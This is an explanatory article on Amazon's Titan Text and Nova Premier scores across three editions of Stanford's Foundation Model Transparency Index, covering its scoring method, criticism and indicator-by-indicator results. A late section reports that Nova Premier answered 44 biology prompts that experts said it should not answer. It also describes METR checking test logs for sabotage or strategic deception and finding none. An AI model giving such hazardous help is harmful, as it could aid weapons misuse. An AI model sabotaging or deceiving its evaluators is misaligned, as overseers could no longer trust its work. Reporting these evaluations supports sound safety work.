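# Amazon's scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

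## How the Index scores a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they tell the public about their main AI model. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people adapt to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Amazon's Titan and Nova models. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models run the Index with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Amazon appears in all three, with scores of 12, 41 and 39.

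The Index rates how much a company discloses publicly, not how safe its models are, how well they work, or how the company behaves. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Stanford HAI's launch announcement, gives the example of a company that earns a point for disclosing that it does not pay its workers a living wage. The reasoning is that regulators cannot act on facts they do not have. Under this approach, a company with poor practices can score well, and a careful company that publishes little will score badly.

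The Center and its parent institute have industry partnerships with some of the companies they score, including Google and IBM. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose these ties in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and state that the ties did not affect the results. IBM came first in that edition, so a sceptic might want more evidence than this assurance. The team publishes its reasons for each indicator, so outsiders can check the scoring.

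### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company and gives one point for each yes. The indicators fall into three domains. Upstream indicators cover what the company builds the model from, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Model indicators cover the model's size, architecture, capabilities and risks, and how the company tested for those risks. Downstream indicators cover distribution and use, from the terms of service to the number of people affected. Each domain is divided into subdomains. In 2023, for example, the compute subdomain had seven indicators, including ones on hardware, energy use and carbon emissions.

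All indicators count equally. Publishing terms of service earns as much as disclosing how much energy training used, and a subject carries more weight only if it has more indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the journal version of the first edition's paper, that yes-or-no scoring with narrow criteria leaves less room for subjective judgement, though they accept that it can lose useful detail.

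The team scores each company on one model, its flagship. In 2023 the team picked the flagship, looking for the company's most prominent or most capable model. Since 2024, companies that take part have chosen their own and are told to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. A score can change when the flagship changes, even if the company's practices stay the same. Mistral, a French developer, was scored in 2024 on a model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone could download. In 2025 it was scored on a closed model and lost the point for open weights.

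Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements by discussion. They initially agreed on 85.2% of the first edition's 1,000 scores, 85.3% of the second's 1,400 and 89.4% of the third's 1,300. A company gets a point only if it states the information outright or links to it, so vague statements don't count.

Each company then sees its draft scores and may contest them. In 2023, companies had two weeks to respond and could cite only information that was already public on September 15 of that year. Eight of the ten companies contested specific scores, nearly nine each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points. By 2025, this stage lasted weeks and involved emails and meetings, and companies could also update their disclosures. They did so on about 19 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues, and the average score rose by 9.71 points between the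 draft and final versions.

### Points for saying no

A company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a practice. If its documentation states, for example, that users have no way to send feedback, the team generally awards the point for the feedback indicator, because the public now knows the answer. A company that discloses nothing on an indicator gets no point for it. Bommasani and colleagues called statements that a practice was absent exceedingly rare in 2023. They became more common the next year, once companies were answering the questions one by one. Several companies stated in 2024 that they had used no human labour to create their training data, which is also relevant to the questions about wages, location and labour protections.

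The 2025 rules also let a company earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computing power can name the cloud provider that has the energy figures. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally gives the point as long as the company says so clearly.

A company can earn full points for usage data without publishing detailed usage statistics. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, did so in 2025 after disclosing that it lacks key information from the firms that deploy its models. No company in that edition published detailed statistics on how much its model was used. Writer's disclosure is honest and useful, but a reader who sees only the 100% score would probably assume that the company had published such statistics.

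### From searching to asking

In 2023 the researchers gathered all the information themselves by going through company websites and running a fixed set of Google searches for each developer. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, defended this approach in the launch announcement, saying that the team considered a company not to have been transparent if a rigorous search found nothing.

For the second edition, the team stopped searching for the information itself and asked companies to write transparency reports that answered the indicators one at a time. It later published each report with the scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for the change, including that the team's search might have missed information, that it was often unclear whether a web page answered an indicator, and that the work was expensive. The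 100 indicators and the standard for each point did not change.

Companies could also use these reports to disclose information they had never made public. The team approached 19 companies, and the 14 that wrote reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The eight companies that had also been in the first edition gained 19 points on average. Much of the rise therefore reflects information that companies released because the researchers asked for it. The improvement was real, since the public learned something new, but it is weaker evidence that companies had changed what they publish of their own accord.

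Participation then dropped in the 2025 edition, when the researchers contacted 23 companies and only seven, including Amazon, submitted reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the edition's official page, the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

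The team-written reports scored about half as much as the companies' own. Part of the gap comes from the method, since outsiders cannot find what a company has never published, but part seems to reflect differences between the companies themselves. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log or downloadable weights, so who wrote the report should make no difference. Companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others 3.5, though this gap is smaller than the one in overall scores.

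For those six companies, the team also ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, and people checked its findings. The agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Extra information does not always add a point, but the human searchers were following the 2023 method, so the first edition's scores, which were produced without an agent, may be somewhat too low.

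### The 2025 rewrite

The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new, nine are unchanged, and 36 derive from older ones that the team modified, split or merged.

Some of the new standards are stricter. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which allowed uninformative statements, such as that a language model can generate text. A company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised in post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on bulk data. It must also release the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation, where the earlier standard was unclear.

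The team also made one requirement easier to meet by asking for only the five largest data sources of each kind, instead of all of them. It added subjects that hardly came up in 2023, including synthetic training data and the protocols that let AI agents work with other software. It also asked more questions about the company itself, such as how it organises the staff who build the model. The upstream domain grew from 32 indicators to 34 and the downstream domain from 35 to 36, while the model domain shrank from 33 to 30.

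### Averages across the three editions

| Edition | Who compiled the information | Companies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Index team | 10 | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | The companies | 14 | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies; the team for six others | 13 | 40.69 | 14–95 |

The first two averages are based on the same questions and differ mainly in how the answers were collected and which companies took part. The third also used different questions. Wan and colleagues describe the fall from 58 as a decline in transparency, but they also list other possible causes, including the new indicators, the different set of companies and the team-written reports.

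Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average between 2024 and 2025 comes from the change in which companies were scored. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, a drop of six points. That smaller drop reflects both stricter questions and companies disclosing less, and the total scores alone don't show how much each contributed. One example of reduced disclosure is OpenAI, which named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025.

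### Criticism and reply

Eight days after the Index launched in 2023, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticized its whole design in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a post on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers consider a model transparent when its data, weights and evaluation procedures are open. By EleutherAI's count, access to weights and training data was worth 3 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48, although its makers had refused to reveal its size, architecture or training data. The critics thought a research community's index would have given it zero.

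The critics tested the Index on BLOOMZ, an openly released language model from a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. BLOOMZ lost points for not reporting information such as its users' market sectors, which the makers of a freely downloadable model have no way of knowing. The critics wrote that it also lost points for information that was available in papers linked from its documentation. They gave it a corrected score of 85, while no official score that year was above 54. They acknowledged that they had a stake in the result, because they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had.

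They also predicted that companies would game the Index. A company could hire staff to write a document for every item on the checklist and rise in the ranking without changing anything that matters.

Bommasani and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, and others in their paper. They replied that releasing weights openly helps a developer on six indicators, but the critics found that GPT-4 had five of those six points without releasing its weights, which weakens the reply. Bommasani and colleagues make a stronger case for including downstream use. They argue that use is the most direct way AI affects society, and that an open developer can be fully transparent by making clear what it does and does not monitor. They chose BLOOMZ because they wanted to follow Hugging Face over time as a company. The paper lists gaming among the known limits of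 transparency.

The complaint about open models hardly applies to Amazon, which keeps its flagship model's weights closed and sells access through its cloud service. The complaint about paperwork does apply, and later results partly support it. Wan and colleagues themselves conclude that the effort a company puts into the process considerably influences its score. But wealthier companies have not always ranked higher. In 2025 two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, finished well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta.

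Some of the 2025 changes partly address the critics' objections, though open weights are still worth one point. The critics had argued that developers who rent computing power may not know their energy use, and the rule about naming whoever holds missing information deals with this. The team credits that rule partly to talks with companies. Nathan Lambert, the first author of the critique, was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

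## Titan Text's scores: 12 in October 2023 and 41 in May 2024

Titan Text is a family of language models that Amazon built for business customers to write and summarise text, extract information and answer questions. Amazon announced Titan in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023) alongside Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which it sells its own models and those of other developers, such as Anthropic and Stability AI. Titan Text then spent more than seven months in private preview, open only to selected customers. On November 29, AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud division, announced the general release of two versions, Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite.

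The first edition's cut-off date was September 15, 2023, so the team scored Titan Text while it was still in preview. For the second edition, Amazon submitted Titan Text Express, which had been on general sale for two to three months. Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41. Possible reasons include the launch and the change in method, as Amazon now wrote its own answers to the indicators.

### The first 12 points

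Amazon came last of the ten companies in 2023. The next-lowest score was in the low 20s, and Meta led with 54. Two of Amazon's 12 points were for stating what kind of input Titan Text takes and what kind of output it produces, basic facts that all ten companies disclosed, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Three more points came from the distribution subdomain, which covers how a model reaches its users. Amazon's 43% there (three of seven indicators) was its best result in any of the larger subdomains. The other seven points also concerned the model or its use, so Amazon scored nothing for disclosing how it built Titan Text.

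Amazon scored zero on all 32 upstream indicators. It also scored zero on the 17 indicators covering the model's risks, user feedback and the model's impact on society. All 12 points came from the remaining 51 indicators.

Amazon's zero on the upstream indicators was not unusual for a company with a closed model. AI21 Labs and Inflection also scored zero, and Bommasani and colleagues put the average for closed developers at 9%, or about three points. Amazon fell further below the average on the downstream indicators, scoring at most ten of 35 points while closed developers averaged 43%, or about 15.

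Some news reports gave Amazon's score as 11, including Tong's early Reuters story, *Stanford researchers issue AI transparency report, urge tech companies to reveal more*, but the published paper gives 12. The story also put Meta's and OpenAI's models one point below their published scores. The team may have changed a single indicator for several companies late in the process, which would explain all three differences better than a successful appeal by Amazon alone.

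### Was it too early to score Titan Text?

Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss said that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it was "premature" to judge a model's transparency before general release, as quoted in Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). He did not dispute any particular score in that statement.

Lazzaro (2023), in *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, reported that Amazon and every other company except AI21 Labs and Google had privately contested specific scores. The Index team had promised to keep the correspondence private, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead authors, would not tell her how Amazon had responded, so the public does not know which points Amazon asked for or whether it got any of them.

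Strauss's argument is reasonable for some of the missing information. Companies usually write much of their customer documentation for a product's launch, including descriptions of what the product can do and the rules for using it. The November launch notice, for example, described Titan Text Express as optimised for English and gave its context length, the amount of text it can handle at once, as up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A company still testing a product with a few customers may not have settled such details, which could explain part of Amazon's low downstream score.

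The argument also seems to apply to the seven impact indicators, which cover matters such as how many people a model affects, where, and in which industries. A model in preview has few users to count. But companies with widely used products also disclosed almost nothing about these matters. The average impact score in 2023 was 11%, less than one point out of seven, so Amazon fell very little behind its competitors on these indicators. The rules also allowed Amazon to try for points by stating what did not yet exist.

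The argument is much weaker for the upstream indicators. Amazon had to gather data and use computing power to train Titan Text before any customer could try it. It might have retrained the model before launch, which would have changed some figures, but it could still have published figures for the preview version. AI21 Labs and Inflection had both released their models and still scored zero upstream, so companies do not necessarily disclose this information when they release a model. Better evidence is that Amazon earned only three of the 32 upstream points after Titan Text Express went on general sale.

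Preview customers also had a practical reason to want this information, because Amazon offered them other developers' models on the same service. Two of those developers, Anthropic and Stability AI, scored 36 and 47 in the same edition, compared with Amazon's 12 for Titan Text.

### The 41 points of May 2024

Amazon's second score put it 13th of 14 companies, ahead of only Adept, a start-up that scored 33. The table compares Amazon's points in each domain with the average for all 14 companies, rounded to whole points.

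| Domain | Indicators | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | 3 | 15 |
| Model | 33 | 19 | 20 |
| Downstream | 35 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 58 |

In May 2024, Amazon scored close to average on the model itself and somewhat below average on the downstream indicators, which cover distribution and use. Its low rank came mainly from the upstream indicators, where it withheld information about how it built the model. These accounted for about 12 of the 17 points separating it from the average. In 2023, Amazon had also trailed other closed developers by a wide margin on the downstream indicators, but by May 2024 it had caught up on much of what a customer would want to read.

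Other companies had become more open on these upstream matters. The share of points for computing power earned by the companies in each edition rose from 17% to 51%, Bommasani and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper. Six companies disclosed new information about how much computing they had used, and four about energy. Although such figures can be commercially sensitive, Writer, a much smaller company than Amazon, disclosed that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

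Amazon's score rose by 29 points. Among the eight companies scored in both editions, only AI21 Labs (50 points) and the group around Hugging Face (32 points) gained more. However, Amazon had started with the lowest score, and in May 2024 it still had the lowest of the eight.

### Where the extra 29 points came from

Amazon's transparency report marks five indicators as new disclosures from the 2024 process, and four of them earned a point. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which earned them 14.2 points. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated text.

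Without those four points, Amazon would have scored 37, still 25 more than in 2023, so most of the rise must have come from information that was already public when the second edition's process began in December 2023 and January 2024. Amazon had published some of it around the November launch. Some may have been public earlier without earning a point in the researchers' 2023 search. The totals alone are not enough to tell how many points came from each.

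Many of the points likely came from the AI Service Card for Titan Text. AWS publishes these cards to describe a model's intended uses, limits, design and test results. Most of this information falls within the model domain, where Amazon earned 19 points. AWS also uses the cards to direct customers to documents relevant to the downstream indicators. For example, in the card for Titan Text Premier, a later model in the family, AWS (2024) refers readers to its responsible AI policy, acceptable use policy and service terms.

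A document like this helps Amazon sell the model, because customers need to know what a model does well and where it fails before they build a product on it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies across the industry scored highest where disclosure makes a model easier and more appealing to use. In 2024 companies averaged 89% on capabilities and on documentation for businesses that build on a model, but 34% on training data. Amazon's results follow this pattern closely. A customer can use Titan Text Express without knowing who labelled its training data or how much electricity its training used, so Amazon had less commercial reason to publish those facts.

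At least one of the new disclosures also relied on older material. Asked to clarify how its rules for customers fit with its rules for the model's behaviour, Amazon cited the Bedrock user guide, which already described automated abuse detection. It added that it may ask customers about their use of the service and suspend those who will not comply. The answer made the policy easier to understand, but much of its substance was already public.

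Amazon's reluctance to release new information also explains much of its low rank. Without the points for new disclosures, the average score in 2024 would have been about 44 and Amazon's would have been 37, a gap of seven points. With them, the gap was 17. AI21 Labs gained more by answering more fully. Like Amazon, it had scored zero upstream in 2023, and the team scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions. New information made up roughly half of its points in 2024, compared with about a tenth of Amazon's.

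The Index may still have influenced Amazon in ways the label "new disclosure" does not capture. Amazon learned its first score before the November launch, and its staff could have written the launch documents with the indicators in mind. No public evidence settles whether they did, and Bommasani and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to establish why a company changes its disclosures. The launch alone gave Amazon a strong reason to publish customer documentation, so attributing four points directly to the 2024 process is easier to defend than attributing all 29 to the Index.

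### Three answers that earned no point

The team also judged some answers in Amazon's report insufficient. For the question about the licences for Titan Text Express's training data, Amazon named its data sources only by type, and the team gave no point. The wording appears to come from a statement that Amazon prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. *AI Safety Summit*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the statement to October 2023. A rights holder cannot tell from a list of source types whether Amazon used a particular work, or under what terms. Only the group around Hugging Face earned the point for licence status.

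Amazon's only new disclosure that did not earn a point was about its mitigations, the measures it takes to make the model less likely to cause harm. The indicator was for demonstrating the mitigations, and a company can describe a safeguard without showing how it changes the model's behaviour. Similarly, several other companies said that their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage but received no point because they did not disclose enough detail.

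Amazon received no point for evaluating unintentional harm, meaning harm the user does not intend, such as biased or false output. It did receive a point for the reproducibility of those evaluations. The two scores can be consistent, because outsiders may be able to repeat a test that is too limited to count as a rigorous evaluation. But a reader who saw only the reproducibility point could easily assume that Amazon had tested the model adequately. Requiring Amazon to earn the evaluation point first would lower its score from 41 to 40 and leave its rank unchanged.

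## Nova Premier's score of 39 in December 2025

For the December 2025 edition, Amazon chose Nova Premier, released that April, as its flagship. The model takes in text, images and video and answers in text. In the technical report and model card for the launch, Amazon (2025) called it its most capable multimodal model and said it could work through 400 pages of text or a 90-minute video at once. Amazon again wrote its own transparency report and scored 39.

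Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon's answer, the score and the scorers' reason for each indicator. Amazon earned 6 of the 34 points for how it built the model (upstream), 15 of the 30 for the model itself and 18 of the 36 for the model's use (downstream). The six upstream points were for stating how it acquires data, why it generates synthetic data, how it processes data, whose computers it used (its own), the stages of training and the aim of each stage.

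The table shows Amazon's results in the 15 larger subdomains, next to the averages that Wan and colleagues report for all 13 companies.

| Subdomain | Amazon's points | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 2 of 12 | 17% | 31% |
| Data properties | 0 of 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 1 of 9 | 11% | 26% |
| Model information | 0 of 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Model access | 2 of 4 | 50% | 40% |
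| Capabilities | 2 of 4 | 50% | 40% |
| Risks | 2 of 5 | 40% | 32% |
| Model mitigations | 3 of 5 | 60% | 37% |
| Release | 6 of 8 | 75% | 69% |
| Usage data | 1 of 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Impact | 0 of 7 | 0% | 29% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 4 of 7 | 57% | 43% |
| Model behaviour policy | 3 of 4 | 75% | 67% |
| Acceptable use policy | 4 of 5 | 80% | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 of 5 | 100% | 75% |

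Amazon earned its other four points in smaller subdomains: two for training methods, one for data processing and one for accountability.

Amazon scored above the average in nine of the 15 subdomains, all of them about access, testing, safeguards, rules or release. It scored below the average on data, computing, the model's make-up, usage and impact. Amazon scored zero on data properties, as did seven other companies, and on model information, as did five others. It also scored zero on impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products, as did only Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

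### Sixth of thirteen companies

Amazon's score of 39 ranked sixth, although it was just below the average of 40.69. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) raised the average, and the other ten companies averaged about 30. The median score was OpenAI's 35.

Amazon looks less open when compared only with the other companies that wrote their own reports. The seven in this group averaged 54, and Amazon ranked fifth. Anthropic scored 46 even though the Index team wrote the first version of its report.

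Amazon also scored low for a company that sells to businesses. Wan and colleagues grouped it with three other such developers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which averaged 78, twice Amazon's score. They suggest that business customers give a developer more reason to be open, because those customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. They based the grouping on whether a company offers a mobile app, direct access for programmers, or both. It is debatable, because Amazon also offers Nova models to the public on a website, nova.amazon.com, and has stated that they help run its Alexa+ assistant.

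Google, which scored 41, had the pattern of points most similar to Amazon's. The two had the same result on 82 of the 100 indicators. Both earned the point on 31 of these and missed it on 51, so much of the resemblance lies in what neither company disclosed. Of the other 18 points, Google earned ten and Amazon eight. Amazon also matched xAI on 73 indicators, although xAI scored only 14.

Amazon and Google both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The five Forum members scored by the Index all ranked in the middle, from Anthropic in fourth to Meta in ninth with a score of 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. They add that smaller companies are more willing to disclose how they build their models, while Forum members have more resources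 for writing policies on use and behaviour. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

The point about resources fits Amazon well, given its 80% on acceptable use policy and zero on data properties. The point about rank is harder to test, because companies that guard the same commercial secrets and publish the same kinds of legal documents would get similar scores even if none of them cared about its rank. Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70 indicators, so a similar total did not always mean similar disclosures.

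### Facts Amazon withheld

Amazon lost 61 points. Wan and colleagues counted 33 indicators, roughly half of the loss, on which Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information. It withheld how much computing it used to train Nova Premier, how long training took, what the model cost to build and how it divided computing power among its teams. It also gave no figures for usage, whether by sales channel, country or type of customer, and did not name its largest customers.

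Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists Amazon among ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water. IBM, Writer and Meta disclosed some of this information. A new rule lets a developer name whoever holds its missing energy figures, but it was of little use to Amazon, which trained Nova Premier on its own cloud.

Google sometimes explained why it withheld a fact. For instance, it argued that exact figures for training compute could help competitors work out its methods. Amazon mostly just stated that it did not disclose the information, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had a good reason.

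Amazon may have lost some points because of how it worded these answers. It wrote that its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers was undisclosed, and that it had made no public disclosures about protecting whistleblowers. In each case, it would have earned the point by clearly stating that it had no such policy. The same applied to free credits for outside researchers. Amazon could only have said this if it were true. If it does have the policies, it would have had to describe them to earn the points.

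Amazon wrote that Nova models "are not disclosed to be derived from other models". This leaves open whether Amazon built Nova Premier from an earlier model. Amazon would have earned the point by stating plainly that it had not, or by fully describing the earlier model.

### Answers to a different question

In other entries, Amazon supplied information that did not answer the team's questions. When asked how much data it had used to train the model, Amazon declined to give a figure. It listed context lengths instead, including one million tokens for Nova Premier, but context length does not show how much data a model was trained on.

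Amazon answered a question about who had supplied its human-made training data by describing what it does with human feedback. It answered a request for code to train and run the model by pointing to sample code for Bedrock customers. In reply to two other questions, it gave nearly the same sentence, which named two AWS services that it used to filter data, remove duplicates and enrich data. Amazon received the point for naming its processing methods but not the point for explaining how it carried them out.

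Amazon has a better case for the point on its model's benefits. It cited a test in which a smaller model, Nova Pro, became 20% more accurate at calling other software after learning from Nova Premier's outputs. Under the published rule, any quantitative assessment of benefits or potential benefits earns the point. The scorers withheld it because they wanted evidence of real-world benefits. The rule does not include that requirement, although its example is a classroom trial.

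### Partial answers

The 2025 indicators often ask for several facts together, and a company that leaves one out gets no credit. One indicator requires the type and number of chips used to train the specific model. Amazon said it trained the Nova family on its own Trainium1 chips and Nvidia's A100s and H100s, but it did not say how many it used or which of them it used for Nova Premier.

Amazon's answer on languages was also incomplete. It said that its data covered more than 200 languages and listed 15 that it had emphasised, without giving their shares of the data. It mentioned a licensing agreement with the *New York Times* but not whether the newspaper was its only source of licensed data. Only IBM earned the point for licensed data. On the model's basic properties, Amazon gave the types of input and output but not the number of parameters or a full description of the architecture.

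Some of these partial answers are still useful to customers. Amazon's answer about user data, for example, would matter to a business deciding where to use Nova Premier. Amazon stated that it does not train its models on Bedrock customers' prompts or the replies they get. But on nova.amazon.com, it keeps users' interactions and may use them to develop its services, including AI models. The scorers gave this answer no point, partly because Amazon had not made clear whether the website was its only source of such data.

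Amazon also named outside organisations that had tested the model before release. They included ActiveFence and Innodata, which try to provoke harmful output, and METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Amazon said that it pays its evaluators but did not disclose the terms of their work, so outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator could publish a finding that Amazon disliked. Amazon did earn the point for naming the parties it contracts to evaluate risks, because the scorers interpreted its list as complete.

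Amazon listed the G7's Hiroshima process and two AI safety summits among its government commitments but left out the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. The team gave no point because it wanted a full list. Amazon followed up on the G7 commitment that autumn with its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the Nova models.

### The missing risk results

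Amazon earned a point for listing the risks it had considered, under five headings: frontier risks, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. It listed three frontier risks, the most severe kind: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. To earn the next point, Amazon needed to publish measured results for most of the risks it listed.

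Amazon had results under only two of the five headings. For safety, it reported that Nova models responded safely to more than 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts, which was an average for the whole family rather than a figure for Nova Premier. It said it had no quantitative results for fairness, robustness or privacy. Counting each risk separately would not have helped, because Amazon had results for four of eight, not a majority. Amazon might have earned both points with a shorter list of risks, so the rule gives companies some reason to leave out risks they have not measured.

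The frontier results come from *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon's own researchers. It concluded that the model was safe to release under Amazon's safety framework. Amazon copied several of the paper's test scores into its transparency report, including 84% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. The scores measure the model's knowledge, but not whether it would provide that information to a user who asked.

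The paper also describes a test closer to that question, but Amazon did not mention the test in its answer on risk results. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Nova Premier 120 prompts about biology and the delivery of biological agents. The model refused 17% of them and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. A model crosses that threshold if it could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a biological weapon.

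METR examined records of six AI research tasks and found that Nova Premier's solutions either did not work or fell well short of the reference solutions. It also reviewed logs of simulated high-stakes research and saw no signs of sabotage or strategic deception. Because Amazon's safety filters had been running, METR recommended repeating some of the simulations with the filters off.

The results also came late. Under the indicator, companies should publish risk results when they release the model. In its April model card, Amazon named the tests and said Nova Premier was below all three frontier thresholds, but gave no scores. The paper followed in July. The scorers did not mention the delay and based their decision only on the missing risks.

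### Points that reveal little

Amazon earned a point for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body or AI safety institute. The rule on absent practices allows this, but a reader who sees only the score could easily take the point as a sign of government oversight.

Amazon also stated that no third party has direct access to its training data and that it does not release Nova Premier's weights. Unlike some of its other denials, these earned no points, because the two indicators require a company to grant access, not just describe its practice.

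Amazon earned another point for saying that it gives nobody specialised access to its models. The team's definition of specialised access can include early access, and elsewhere in the same report Amazon described a private beta in which outside customers used Nova Premier for four to five weeks before general release. Amazon may have meant that it offered no special access after the launch, but it did not say so. The team's rule for this point calls for figures on how many users have such access. IBM was the only other company to earn it.

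Amazon's bug bounty, which rewards people who report security flaws, earned two points, one for the programme and one for having a process through which outsiders can report flaws in the model. Its terms forbid participants to share their findings with any third party, publicly or privately, which hinders researchers who want to warn other users about a flaw. The scorers quoted this restriction when explaining their decision but still gave the point because Amazon had disclosed its rules.

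The perfect score on downstream mitigations, which are protections for people who use the model or build on it, also needs careful interpretation. Two of the five points are based on the same tool, Bedrock's automated abuse detection, which also earned Amazon a point for enforcing its acceptable use policy. Another of the five was for disclosing how people can detect the model's output. Amazon answered that Nova Premier's text has no watermark, though its image and video models support watermarks.

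The scorers were also generous on the indicator for disclosing a roadmap of upcoming models or features. Amazon cited three models it had announced in 2024, two of which it had already launched. The scorers accepted this because Amazon had previously announced models in advance.

### What Amazon added during scoring

Five of Amazon's entries contain additions marked "Updated", which date from its exchange with the scorers. An average of about 19 entries per company changed, so Amazon may have done less than most at this stage, although the label may not cover every clarification it made.

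Amazon's clearest gain was on the stages of release. It first wrote that it had no disclosure to make, but the scorers gave it the point after it described the private beta and said it had run further evaluations between the beta and general release to reduce risks.

Amazon also earned the point for evaluating the model's capabilities, after directing the scorers to the results in its technical report. The results had been public since April and included several tests on which competitors did better. For example, Nova Premier solved 42.4% of a set of real programming problems, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3%.

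The other three additions earned no points. Amazon again linked to the prompts from its capability tests. The scorers found no code there and prompts for only 12 of the 16 tests, although Amazon had promised them for all 16 in the model card. Amazon also added the frontier risk results and a statement that it pays its outside evaluators. It had named those evaluators in the April model card without mentioning payment, so the exchange made a relevant fact public.

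Amazon does not appear to have commented publicly on its score of 39, and Stanford HAI's announcement included no statement from the company.

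## What Amazon began, stopped and continued withholding

Amazon's totals for 2024 and 2025 are only two points apart, but the index's team rewrote most of the questions in between. A point gained or lost may therefore reflect a new rule, so what Amazon wrote is a better guide to its practice. Amazon began publishing more about how it handles severe risks and stopped explaining how it manages new versions of its models. It still withheld the basic facts about training that it had withheld in 2023.

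### Points lost to stricter questions

Some of Amazon's apparent losses arose because the team combined old indicators. In 2023, Amazon earned two points for stating its model's input and output types. Doing the same for Nova Premier earned none, because a single indicator now covered both along with the model's size, components and architecture.

The earlier editions had separate indicators for whether users could send feedback and whether the company published a summary of it. In 2025 a company had to do both for one point. Amazon described a feedback form in its AI Service Card, a feedback feature in the Bedrock console and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on nova.amazon.com. According to Stanford CRFM, it did not get the point because it published no summary.

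Amazon also disclosed only part of what the indicator on running the model covers. It cited measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, showing that Nova Premier takes 0.9 seconds to produce its first token and then generates 63 tokens a second. Amazon gave no figure for how much computing the model uses to answer.

The team now asks how a user's request to delete their data affects training data. Amazon pointed to its privacy notices, including one specifically about training its own models, but the scorers could not tell what happens to training data after such a request. Wan and colleagues found the same omission in the privacy policies of Google, Meta and others.

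In 2024 Amazon earned a point for the reproducibility of its tests for unintentional harm. In 2025 it stated that it does not release the code or prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Amazon may have published no less than before, since the earlier standard was unclear. Its published prompts leave out four capability tests, but the makers of two of those tests had already published the prompts. Even with a complete set of prompts, Amazon would have missed this point because it did not release the code.

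### Less information about new versions

Versioning is the clearest case of Amazon disclosing less. In 2024 Amazon wrote that the Bedrock console labelled each Titan model with its version number. It warned customers that a new version could perform differently on their tasks, and promised to notify them of new releases and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it wrote that it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for the Nova models, and added only that Bedrock assigns each model a lifecycle stage.

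The 2025 indicator requires a company to provide a version label and explain how it updates and retires models and how it tells users. The scorers accepted the lifecycle stages as information about retirement, but they found nothing on versioning. But the stricter rule cannot explain why Amazon dropped the warning and the promise, and Wan and colleagues list the change as an example of companies disclosing less than before.

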